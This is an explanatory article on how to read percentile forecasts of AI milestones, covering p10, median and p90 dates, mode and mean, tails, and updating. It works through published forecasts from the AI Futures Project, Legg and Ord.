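# How to read percentile forecasts of AI milestones

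## What do p10, p50 and p90 mean in an AI forecast?

A percentile forecast gives a set of dates for an event, each with the probability that the event will have happened by then. In AI forecasts, the event is usually a milestone, meaning a defined level of capability that AI systems have not yet reached, and forecasters usually publish three dates. The p10 is the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance that AI will have reached the milestone. The p50, or median, is the date by which the chance is 50%, and the p90 is the date by which it is 90%.

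The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), regularly publishes forecasts like this. In August 2026, three of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, each forecast when a milestone they call Automated Coder (AC) would arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines AC as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The three gave the following dates.

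| Forecaster | p10 | p50 (median) | p90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

Kokotajlo's row shows that in August 2026 he saw a one-in-ten chance that Automated Coder would exist by January 2027, five months away. He saw an even chance that it would exist by November 2027, so he considered arrival by then as likely as a later arrival or none at all. He saw a nine-in-ten chance that it would exist by April 2030, which leaves a one-in-ten chance that it arrives later or never.

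Each probability covers the whole period up to its date. A p90 of April 2030 means Kokotajlo was 90% sure that Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030, not in that particular month. He put 40% on the 29 months between November 2027 and April 2030, an average of about 1.4% per month. Similarly, a p10 of January 2027 is not a prediction that Automated Coder will arrive that month, because Kokotajlo thought there was a 90% chance that it would not have arrived by then.

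The rows also show how little a single date conveys about a forecast. Kokotajlo and Halstead have the same p10, but their medians are 14 months apart and their p90s are almost 20 years apart.

### From dates to probabilities and back

Behind the three dates is a curve. Let T be the date on which the milestone arrives, which the forecaster does not know. The cumulative distribution function, written F(t), is the probability that the milestone has arrived by date t:

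F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

On a graph with dates along the bottom and probability up the side, F starts near zero and climbs. It cannot fall, because if AI has reached a milestone by June, it has also reached it by July. If the forecaster gives some probability to "never", the curve levels off below 100%.

To find a percentile, one starts from a probability on the same curve and reads off the date. The p10, p50 and p90 are the earliest dates at which F reaches 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90 respectively. Mathematically, the percentile is the inverse of the cumulative distribution. A p90 need not exist. If a forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that the milestone never arrives, their curve levels off at 85%, so they have no p90. All three forecasters in the table have a p90, so none of them can have put more than 10% on "never".

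The probability of arrival between two dates is the difference between the values of F at those dates. Between the p10 and the p90 it is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, so this span is called the 80% interval. A forecaster with sound probabilities should expect the true date to fall outside it one time in five, with one time in ten before the p10 and one time in ten after the p90 or never. Kokotajlo's 80% interval is three years and three months long, Halstead's is 23 years, and Lifland's is 43 years and four months.

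Three percentiles are only three points on the curve. For Halstead two more are available, because the August post also records a 60% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. Put in order, Halstead's points are:

| Date t | Chance that AC has arrived, F(t) |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | 10% |
| January 2029 | 50% |
| January 2030 | 60% |
| January 2035 | 80% |
| January 2050 | 90% |

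January 2030 is therefore Halstead's p60 and January 2035 the p80. Subtraction gives a 10% chance of arrival during 2029 and a 20% chance over the next five years. If a forecaster has published no other points, we know only that F at a date between two published ones lies between their values. For example, Lifland's chance of Automated Coder before 2028 must be at least 10%, since the p10 is June 2027, and at most 50%, since the median is January 2030. The three dates also don't determine the most likely year (the mode) or the average date (the mean), either of which may differ from the median.

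In many public forecasts, the forecaster instead fixes a date and gives a probability for it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal" artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. This is one point on Legg's curve, and because the probability is 50%, 2028 is also Legg's median.

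A probability other than 50% shows only whether the median falls before or after a given date. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so that F(end of 2027) = 0.65 and the end of 2027 is the forecaster's p65. The curve must pass 10% and 50% before it reaches 65%, so the p10 and the median both fall before 2028. The p90, if there is one, falls after 2027. The 65% figure does not determine how long before 2028 the median falls, because a curve that crosses 50% in March 2027 and one that crosses it in November 2027 can both reach 65% by the end of the year. It also does not determine how the remaining 35% is divided among 2028, later years and "never".

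The phrase "by 2028" in Legg's forecast can mean before 2028 begins or before it ends, and the two readings put the median a year apart. The phrase "before 2028" has only the first meaning.

### The milestone, the date and the conditions

A percentile date is only meaningful for a specified milestone, because the same person can have different dates for milestones that sound alike. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder was November 2027. Kokotajlo's median for Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was about a year later, with a 50% chance of arrival before 2029, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). SAR is roughly the point at which a company would choose to rely on automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. If a newspaper referred to "Kokotajlo's median for superhuman AI", it could mean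 either date.

Legg's 50% forecast for 2028 is for minimal AGI, which The Decoder reports he defines as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. Shortening the forecast to "50% chance of AGI by 2028" may therefore lead readers to expect full AGI several years earlier than Legg did. Readers also can't compare Legg's 50% with the Automated Coder table to decide who expects faster progress, because minimal AGI covers the range of tasks ordinary people can do, while Automated Coder covers one skilled trade inside one company.

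The definition of Automated Coder is also easy to misread. It depends on what a company would prefer if it had to choose, so AI could reach the milestone without any company dismissing an engineer, and the table is not a forecast of layoffs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things that people may be predicting when they talk about AI "timelines", from the development of a system with particular capabilities, through its effects in the physical world, to the death of every human being. Years could separate one item from the next.

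The date of a forecast also matters, because a percentile depends on what the forecaster knew at the time. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August the medians were November 2027 and January 2030. A writer who accurately quoted any of Kokotajlo's three medians could still mislead readers by omitting its date. The August figures are also out of date, since Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts again in November.

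A forecast also needs updating when the milestone hasn't arrived. Suppose January 2027 ends without Automated Coder and Kokotajlo has learned nothing else relevant. The 10% probability of arrival by then drops to zero, and the remaining 90% has to be scaled up to 100%. The chance of arrival by November 2027 becomes (50 − 10) / 90, or about 44%. The median therefore moves a little later than November 2027, even though Kokotajlo has not changed any opinion about how AI develops.

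Finally, a forecast may hold only under stated conditions. Lifland and colleagues made their August forecasts on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They set aside the possibility that a government steps in to slow it down, for instance. Their figures are conditional probabilities: the chance that the milestone arrives by a date, given that nobody deliberately holds it back. To get from there to the chance that it will in fact arrive, a reader has to add a view of politics:

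P(arrival by t) = P(no slowdown) × P(arrival by t, given no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(arrival by t, given a slowdown)

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader accepts Kokotajlo's median but sees a 20% chance of a slowdown strict enough to rule out Automated Coder before the end of 2027. For that reader, the chance of arrival by November 2027 is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 0% = 40%. November 2027 is therefore Kokotajlo's p50 but the reader's p40, even though they agree about the technology.

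The condition also complicates comparisons over time. The group's earlier supplementary material implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some forecasters had assumed there would be none. Part of any shift between an older figure and an August one may therefore come from a change in the question.

### Where the same symbols mean something else

Readers who know percentiles from the oil and gas industry will be used to the opposite order. In *Uncertainty range in production forecasting*, on the Society of Petroleum Engineers' PetroWiki, P90 is the low estimate of how much oil or gas a project will recover and P10 is the high one, because the number is the probability that the recovered quantity will equal or exceed the estimate. Moridis (2020), a petroleum engineering dissertation, defines P90 the same way.

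Suppose engineers give an oil field a P90 of 20 million barrels, a P50 of 35 million and a P10 of 60 million. They are 90% confident of getting at least 20 million barrels and only 10% confident of getting 60 million or more. AI forecasters instead use the probability that a value will be at or below a given number, so the engineers' P90 corresponds to the 10th percentile in an AI forecast. The median is the same under both conventions.

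In both usages, 90 marks the claim the forecaster is surest of. For a quantity of oil, the natural claim is "at least this much", which is safer for smaller amounts, while for an arrival date it is "by this date", which is safer for later dates. A reader who applied the oil convention to the table above would misread "P90 April 2030" as a 90% chance that Automated Coder arrives in April 2030 or later, when Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it arrives by then.

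The other clash is with the 50% time horizon, a measure used in AI research and published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its figures often appear in the same articles as forecasts of AI milestones, but the 50% is a success rate on tasks, not the probability of a date. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours.

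To find the figure, METR first estimates how long a human expert takes over each task in a large collection, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has the AI agent attempt the tasks and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that in this case falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The standard form of the fit, as Fithian (2026) notes in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. One can write such a curve as

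P(success on a task of length d) = 1 / (1 + (d/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls off and h is the 50% time horizon. When d equals h the fraction is exactly one half. For 80% success, (d/h)^b has to come down to one quarter, so the task must be shorter than h. Here a higher percentage goes with a smaller number. In a forecast of arrival dates, a higher percentage goes with a later date.

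The 50% in a 50% time horizon is an average success rate over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for the AI. METR tested an agent running GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR (2026) has also warned that a 50% horizon does not mean that people can hand all shorter tasks to AI, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

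METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a "P50 doubling time" of about 131 days for models released since 2023. This is the time in which the 50% time horizon doubles. A reader used to percentile forecasts is likely to mistake it for the median of a distribution over doubling times. The paper gives the uncertainty about the doubling time separately, as a range from 107 to 161 days.

A single phrase can include both a percentile and a success rate. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo lowered his "median estimate for the 80% time horizon requirement" for Automated Coder from three years to one in April 2026. The 80% is the success rate the AI would need on tasks that take a human a year of work. The median is Kokotajlo's p50, meaning he thought it as likely as not that a horizon of one year or less would be enough.

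## Is the median the most likely year?

In most forecasts of AI milestones, the most likely year (the mode) comes before the median, and the average date (the mean) comes after it. This is because the distribution of arrival dates is right-skewed. Probability rises steeply in the near future, peaks early and then declines slowly over decades.

The August 2026 forecasts for Automated Coder extend further after the median than before it. Kokotajlo's p10 comes 10 months before his median, and his p90 comes 29 months after it. Halstead's gaps are two years and 21 years, and Lifland's are about two and a half years and almost 41 years.

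The median can differ from the most likely year partly because a milestone AI has not yet reached cannot arrive earlier than today, but has no latest possible date. If the median is five years away, the milestone can arrive at most five years before the median, but it could arrive decades after.

Uncertainty about speed has a similar effect. Suppose the remaining work would take four years at the present pace, and a forecaster thinks the pace is as likely to double as to halve. Doubling the pace would bring the milestone forward by two years, but halving it would delay the milestone by four. Evenly balanced uncertainty about the pace therefore spreads the possible dates further on the late side than on the early side.

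### A worked example

A log-normal distribution is a simple way to describe such a waiting time. The logarithm of the wait follows the ordinary bell curve, so a wait of more than twice the median is as likely as a wait of less than half the median. The median and the p90 determine the whole distribution. If the median is 5 years and the p90 is 20 years, or four times the median, then the p10 is a quarter of the median, or 1.25 years.

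The spread of the curve, σ, comes from the distance between the median and the p90. On a bell curve the 90th percentile lies 1.2816 standard deviations above the middle, so

σ = ln(20/5) / 1.2816 ≈ 1.08

The other summaries follow from standard formulas:

mode = median × e^(−σ²) ≈ 5 × 0.31 ≈ 1.6 years

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 5 × 1.80 ≈ 9.0 years

A forecaster with a single set of beliefs could therefore truthfully give 1.6 years (the mode), 5 years (the median) or 9 years (the mean). The chance of arrival is 14% before the mode and about 71% before the mean.

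"Most likely" here means only "more likely than any other single year". Counting from today, the chance of arrival is about 7% in the first year, 13% in the second, 12% in the third, 10% in the fourth and 8% in the fifth. The second year is the most likely, but there is an 87% chance that the milestone arrives in some other year.

The median can be several years later than the most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in each year, provided it has not already arrived. The most likely year is then always the coming one, because the milestone can arrive in a later year only if it has not arrived earlier. The median, however, is more than six years away.

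Kokotajlo's August forecast is close to log-normal. His p10, median and p90 are about 5, 15 and 44 months after the month of publication, each roughly three times the one before. If we assume the forecast is exactly log-normal, it peaks around March 2027, eight months before his median. Lifland's and Halstead's forecasts have longer late tails than a log-normal curve would. Lifland's median wait is about four times the p10 wait, but the p90 wait is about 13 times the median.

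### What a chance of "never" does

Suppose the forecaster in the worked example also sees a 10% chance that the milestone never arrives, and keeps the same log-normal curve for the other 90%. The new median is the date at the original curve's 55.6th percentile, since 50/90 is 55.6%. The other percentiles shift in the same way.

| Summary | No chance of "never" | 10% chance of "never" |
|---|---|---|
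| p10 | 1.25 years | 1.3 years |
| Mode | 1.6 years | 1.6 years |
| Median | 5 years | 5.8 years |
| Mean | 9.0 years | not finite |
| p90 | 20 years | none |

The median moves by about ten months, but the p90 no longer exists, because the curve approaches 90% without reaching it. Even a 5% chance of "never" would push the p90 from 20 years to about 29, while moving the median by only four or five months.

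A forecast has no finite mean if it gives "never" any probability. Koby Lewis's *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (2026) starts from this problem. Lewis had assumed that people who speak of a "two-year AGI timeline" mean the average of their distribution. But AGI might never arrive, perhaps because some other catastrophe comes first or because it is banned indefinitely. The average is then infinite if "never" counts as an infinitely late date, or undefined if it counts as no date.

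Lewis suggests that speakers could instead be referring to the median or to the conditional mean, which averages only over the futures in which AGI arrives. Lewis guesses that most people intend the median, since the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, the research group Epoch AI and a large survey of AI researchers all use it. Some speakers may have no particular measure in mind. A reader replied to Lewis that they usually think in terms of the mode, which makes their timelines sound shorter.

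Suppose three people each announce a two-year timeline, but the first is giving a median, the second a mean, and the third a mode. If each has a log-normal distribution with the same σ as in the worked example, the first sees an even chance of AGI within 2 years, the second within 1.1 years, and the third within 6.4 years.

The conditional mean, however, leaves out the chance of "never". If the forecaster in the worked example raised that chance from 10% to 40%, the conditional mean would stay at 9 years, but the median would move from 5.8 years to about 14. Lewis recommends stating which measure a timeline uses and mentioning any substantial chance that AGI never comes.

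### Kokotajlo's peak, median and p90

In the essay *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses Kokotajlo's forecast at the time for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo saw only a 27% chance that TED-AI would exist by then. His p10 was in 2027, his median in 2030 and his p90 after 2050. In January, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gave the more exact median of December 2030.

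Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year for TED-AI, but he also thought there was a 73% chance that it would not exist by then. A newspaper that reported only the most likely year would have been correct, but most readers would have concluded that he expected TED-AI by 2028.

Ord's figures also imply that 2028, the most likely year, had at most an 18% chance. He calculates that Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029. The p10 was in 2027, so at least 10% of the probability fell before 2028.

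Another weakness of the mode is that, unlike the median, it depends on how one divides up the calendar. Kokotajlo's distribution gave 28% to the current presidential term, 35% to the next one, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. The most likely year fell in the current term, but the most likely term was the next one, because less than three years of the current term remained and the next covers four full years of fairly high probability.

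Ord doesn't think the median is a good summary of this forecast either. He argues that almost everyone would take "4 years" to mean roughly three to five years, when Kokotajlo saw a 10% chance that TED-AI would arrive within about a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25. Ord would rather a policymaker concluded that Kokotajlo had no idea when it would come, though he admits that this undersells the information in the distribution. His objection is strong against a median quoted alone, but much weaker when the p10 and p90 are quoted too, because they give the information that Ord fears readers will miss.

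Ord's own forecast is skewed even more toward later years. It covers the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, about 12 years after he wrote, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

Kokotajlo has since shortened his forecasts, so his figures here illustrate a shape and are no longer his view.

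### Why a story built from likely steps runs fast

Some forecasters arrive at a date by writing a scenario. They start from the present, write down what they think is most likely to happen next, and repeat. Even if each step is a sound judgement, events in the scenario can move faster than its author expects them to in reality.

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of happening on time, and that a delay in one step makes no other delay more likely. The chance that all ten are on time is

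0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

The chance that exactly one step is late is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9, or about 39%, and the chance that two or more are late is about 26%. The story with no delays is still the most likely single story, since the chance that a particular step is the only late one is about 4%. But there are ten stories with exactly one late step, and together they are more likely than the story with no delays.

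If each late step adds six months and no step can finish early, the scenario's date is the forecaster's p35. The median and the mode both come six months later. A scenario built from the most likely outcome at each step can therefore finish before both the median and the most likely arrival date.

In practice, steps can share causes of delay. A shortage of chips might delay several at once, and a good supply might keep them all on time. If the ten steps were always either all late or all on time, the whole scenario would have a 90% chance of being on time. Steps can also finish early and make up for delays elsewhere. But a step scheduled for six months can save at most six months, while it can overrun by years, so the overall error still tends towards delay.

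Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, described a related problem in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research. If a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, an author who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out every month. But the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52%, so a two-year scenario without one is slightly more likely than not to be wrong. Lifland said the team had tried to avoid making the scenario too normal, but probably should have included more dramatic events.

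The AI 2027 scenario was close to the mode and faster than the median. Lifland told AXRP that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years for the events it depicts. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that by publication Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, had moved to 2028, though his mode was still 2027. Other members had later medians, and Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one. This percentile ranks speed, so a scenario faster than 80% of the possibilities has an arrival date at about the p20.

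### Choosing a summary

The best summary of a forecast depends on how the reader will use it. The median is the safest choice for comparing forecasters or following one forecaster over time. It exists whenever the chance of eventual arrival is at least 50%. If the milestone is certain to arrive eventually, the median is also the date with the smallest expected gap from the actual arrival date.

The median is also steadier than the mean or the mode when a forecaster becomes less certain. Suppose the forecaster in the worked example keeps the median at 5 years but doubles the p90 from 20 years to 40. On a log-normal curve, the mean rises from 9 years to about 19, while the mode falls from 1.6 years to about four months. Someone who followed only the mode would think the forecaster now expected the milestone much sooner, when the forecaster has only spread the probability more widely in both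 directions.

The mode, or most likely year, is the best choice for someone who wins a prize only for naming the exact year, even if that year is improbable. An author who must set a scenario in a single year has a similar reason to choose it. Both should also state the chance of arrival by the end of that year, because the mode alone doesn't show whether that chance is 14% or 60%.

The mean is useful when costs build up over time. If a monitoring programme costs $1 million a year until the milestone arrives, its expected total cost in the worked example is about $9 million, not the $5 million that the median might suggest. Any chance of "never" would make the expected cost infinite if the programme had no limit, but real programmes do. If funding stops after 20 years at the latest, the expected cost is about $7.2 million with no chance of "never" and about $8.5 million with a 10% chance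 of it.

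## What do a forecast's early and late tails imply?

The early tail of a forecast is the part before the p10, and the late tail is the part after the p90, including "never". Each holds 10% of the probability, but readers can easily infer more than that from the two dates.

Lifland's August 2026 forecast for Automated Coder has a p10 of June 2027, a median of January 2030 and a p90 of October 2070. A reader who knows only these three dates can answer some questions exactly, but can give only a range for others.

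| Question about Automated Coder | Answer the three dates allow |
|---|---|
| Chance of arrival by the end of 2026 | 0% to 10% |
| Chance of arrival by the end of 2028 | 10% to 50% |
| Chance of arrival by the end of 2040 | 50% to 90% |
| Chance of arrival after October 2070, or never | 10% |
| Chance that it never arrives | 0% to 10% |

### What a p10 does not mean

A p10 is the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance that a milestone will have arrived, so the milestone could arrive earlier. Lifland's p10 for Automated Coder was June 2027, which meant one chance in ten that it would arrive in the ten months between August 2026 and June 2027.

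For the same reason, a p10 is not a worst case. If someone follows ten unrelated milestones, each with a sound p10, the chance that at least one arrives by its p10 is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Calling a p10 a worst case also confuses timing with harm. Early arrival may be worst for a regulator who needs time to prepare, but a patient waiting for a drug that only better AI could design would worry about the late tail.

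A p10 is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving, not the date when they expect it. People can make this mistake with much larger probabilities too. In November 2026, Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thought it a clear mistake to rule out superintelligence that year. But he also worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as their baseline scenario rather than a possibility.

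If a forecast's p10 date passes without an arrival, that is only slight evidence against the forecast, which gave that outcome a 90% chance. Lifland gave Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027. Suppose a second forecaster gave it a 1% chance, and a reader thinks the two forecasters are equally likely to be right. If Automated Coder doesn't arrive by then, the reader's confidence in Lifland should fall from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%. If it does arrive, that confidence should rise to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%.

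### What a p90 does not mean

A forecaster who gives a p90 still sees a one-in-ten chance that the milestone comes later or never, so the p90 isn't a deadline. A distant p90 doesn't mean the forecaster thinks a long wait is likely. Lifland's p90 was 2070, 44 years away, but Lifland saw an even chance that the milestone would arrive within three and a half years. Someone who heard only the p90 might mistake Lifland for a sceptic.

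A late p90 can come from doubt about a model, without any belief in a particular slow future. For example, the AI Futures Project reports that its model gave a 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident, partly because of "unknown unknowns", and lowered the figures to 60% and 80% in an August forecast. The model's p90 must have been after January 2035, but probably not long after. Halstead's own p90 was January 2050, so lowering the probabilities by about ten percentage points seems to have moved the p90 later by a decade or more.

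Lifland also moved the model's forecast later, to allow for undiscovered mistakes in it and a possible shortage of training data. Near the p90 the curve is almost flat, so a small change in probability makes a large change in the date. Two forecasters whose p90s are ten years apart may therefore differ very little in the probabilities they assign.

### Forecasts with the same percentiles can have different tails

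The p10, median and p90 don't determine the shape of either tail. Forecaster A has a log-normal forecast with a p10 of 1.25 years, a median of 5 years and a p90 of 20 years.

Forecaster B agrees with A about everything between 15 months and 20 years. But B has heard that one company may be about to finish such a system, and sees an 8% chance that the milestone arrives within three months and another 2% over the following year. B also thinks that if the milestone hasn't arrived within 20 years, it never will.

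| Chance of arrival within | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.3% | 8% |
| 15 months | 10% | 10% |
| 5 years | 50% | 50% |
| 20 years | 90% | 90% |
| 50 years | 98% | 90% |

Forecasters A and B would publish identical percentiles, yet B thinks arrival within three months is almost 30 times as likely as A does. Someone who needs to know the chance for the next three months has to ask the forecaster for it directly.

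Asking for more percentiles helps less than one might expect, because people can't state their beliefs very precisely. In *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, Gosling (2008) imagined an expert whose beliefs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and who at first gives only a median and two quartiles (the p25 and p75). Infinitely many curves fit these three points, including the Cauchy distribution, which also has a single central peak but much heavier tails.

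Gosling then added the expert's p10 and p90, but allowed each stated percentile to be off by 2.5 percentage points and each value by a twentieth of a standard deviation. Almost any symmetric curve with one peak still fitted. One Cauchy curve within those margins puts about 6% of its probability more than three standard deviations below the median, while the normal curve puts 0.13% there. Gosling recommends showing experts what a fitted curve implies and asking whether they want to revise their answers.

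In AI forecasts, analysts often draw the curve themselves. In the large surveys of AI researchers, each person states only a few points, and the original analysts fitted a gamma distribution, a standard right-skewed curve, to each person's answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* instead uses flexible curves that pass through every stated point. The choice makes little difference to the combined results, but an individual's fitted chance of arrival next month may depend more on the analyst's formula than on the researcher's beliefs.

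### When a date passes without an arrival

Most people find it hard to update a forecast when they have waited and nothing has happened. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) tested students with a problem about a late-night bus. At 11:30 there is a 60% chance that the bus is still running. If it is, it is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute slots before midnight. At 11:55 it still hasn't come.

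The chance that it will come before midnight has fallen from 60% to 20%, while the chance that it will come in the next five minutes has risen from 10% to 20%. None of the 61 students gave a fully correct set of numbers for this problem or for a similar one about searching a desk for a letter. Only 12 saw that the long-run chance falls while the short-run chance rises. In about two-thirds of the answers, students held one of the two probabilities fixed.

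Another student solved the problem by counting. A 60% chance spread evenly over six slots is 10% per slot, so she treated the 40% chance of no bus as four more slots after midnight. By 11:55, five of the ten slots have passed, and only one of the remaining five is before midnight, so the chance that the bus still comes by midnight is 20%.

A percentile forecast can be divided into ten periods, each with a 10% chance of containing the milestone's arrival. The first ends at the p10, and the last starts at the p90 and includes "never". If the p10 passes without the milestone arriving, nine equally likely periods remain, and the new median is halfway through them, at the old 55th percentile. If the old median also passes, five periods remain, and the new median is at the old 75th percentile.

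If the milestone hasn't arrived by the p10 date, the chance that it arrives after the original p90 date, or never, rises from 10% to about 11%. If it still hasn't arrived by the median date, that chance rises to 20%.

In general, suppose date t has passed with no arrival, and the original forecast gave a probability q of arrival by then, so F(t) = q. For any later date s, the new probability is

P(T ≤ s, given T > t) = (F(s) − q) / (1 − q)

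Setting this to one half gives F(s) = (1 + q)/2, so the new median is the old (1 + q)/2 percentile.

Suppose Lifland had kept the August forecast and received no other news. If June 2027 passed without Automated Coder, the chance of it arriving by January 2030 would fall to about 44%, and the chance of it still not having arrived by October 2070 would rise to 11%. If January 2030 also passed without it, that second chance would rise to 20%.

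The new medians depend on the shape of the curve between January 2030 and October 2070, which the three dates don't determine. If the curve is log-normal there, the median would move to about the end of 2030 when the p10 passes, and to late 2039 when the old median passes. If the probability is spread evenly over those four decades, which seems less plausible, the new medians would be early 2035 and mid-2055. Halstead published more points, which put tighter limits on the new median. After January 2027 passes, it would lie between January 2029 and January 2030.

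If Lifland's forecast is log-normal, its median would be less than three and a half years away in August 2026 but almost ten years away in January 2030. Both medians would come from the same original forecast, though a critic might accuse Lifland of pushing the date back to avoid being wrong.

### Does the remaining wait get shorter?

If time passes without the milestone arriving and the forecaster learns nothing else, the median date moves later or stays the same. The remaining wait until that date can get shorter or longer, depending on the shape of the distribution. Forecaster A's log-normal curve gives the following results under these conditions.

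| Time already waited | Median remaining wait | Chance of arrival in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 years | 7% |
| 1.25 years (old p10) | 4.5 years | 14% |
| 5 years (old median) | 5.4 years | 13% |
| 20 years (old p90) | 9.6 years | 8% |

At first, the remaining wait that A should expect gets shorter. But after five years without the milestone, it is slightly longer than at the start, and after 20 years it is almost twice as long, because a long wait suggests that the milestone is one of the hard ones.

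With a still heavier late tail, the remaining wait can grow in proportion to the time already waited. This is Lindy's law, which *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), an astronomy paper, applies to how long signs of alien technology might last. In symbols, if X is the total duration and L the time elapsed so far,

E[X − L, given X ≥ L] = aL

If a is 1, something that has lasted ten years should last ten more on average. The paper uses this rule to derive a power-law distribution, whose tail shrinks much more slowly than a bell curve's.

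*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, published by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formalises the same idea. It updates the chance of AGI to account for nobody having developed it by 2020. One input is the "first-trial probability", roughly how easy AGI seemed before anyone had tried and failed. In a simple version with one trial a year, if this probability is 1 in 100, the yearly chance of success falls to 1 in 150 after 50 years of failure, and the median remaining wait rises from 99 years to 149.

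A long wait for a milestone does not by itself mean that the milestone is close. Waiting longer does bring you closer to the arrival of a bus that will certainly come by midnight, but a milestone may never arrive, or the time already spent may be evidence that it is difficult.

### When there is other news

The condition of "no other news" rarely holds for long in AI forecasting. Automated Coder did not arrive in the three months before the AI Futures Project updated its forecasts in April 2026, which on its own could only have moved the medians later. But Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians each moved more than a year earlier, because other evidence pointing to faster progress outweighed this effect.

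The November revision was a larger surprise. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's model-based forecast from August, the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

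When an outcome given a 4% chance happens, it may be bad luck, or the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model but reached no strong conclusion. By then, all of them thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a large deliberate slowdown in development. In August, even Kokotajlo's median had been the end of 2028.

When a date passes without the milestone, a forecaster discards every future in which it has already arrived and rescales the rest. In part of their revision, Lifland and colleagues similarly discarded the simulated futures that didn't match the 1.7-fold speed-up. In the remaining futures, the median for Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted dates became later, because this implied that the speed-up had grown more slowly than in most of the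 futures they had previously kept.

### Why the tails of two stages don't add up

Forecasts often divide the path to a milestone into stages, such as the time until Automated Coder and the time from then until a more capable system. Adding the stages' p10s usually gives the wrong p10 for the whole path.

Each stage has a 10% chance of finishing within its own p10 time. If the stages are independent, the chance that both do is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they are fully dependent, so that a fast first stage guarantees an equally fast second one, the chance is 10%.

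Suppose each stage, once begun, has a 10% chance of finishing in each year it remains unfinished. The percentiles in years are then as follows.

| | One stage | Two stages, fully dependent | Two stages, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| p10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Median | 6.6 | 13.2 | 15.9 |
| p90 | 21.9 | 43.7 | 36.9 |

Adding the two stages' percentiles gives the correct percentile for the total time only if the stages are fully dependent. If they are independent, the total's p10 is five years, not the two years that addition gives. The chance of finishing both stages within two years is then about 1.9%. This is a little higher than the 1% chance that both stages finish by their p10s, because a very fast stage can make up for one that slightly misses its p10.

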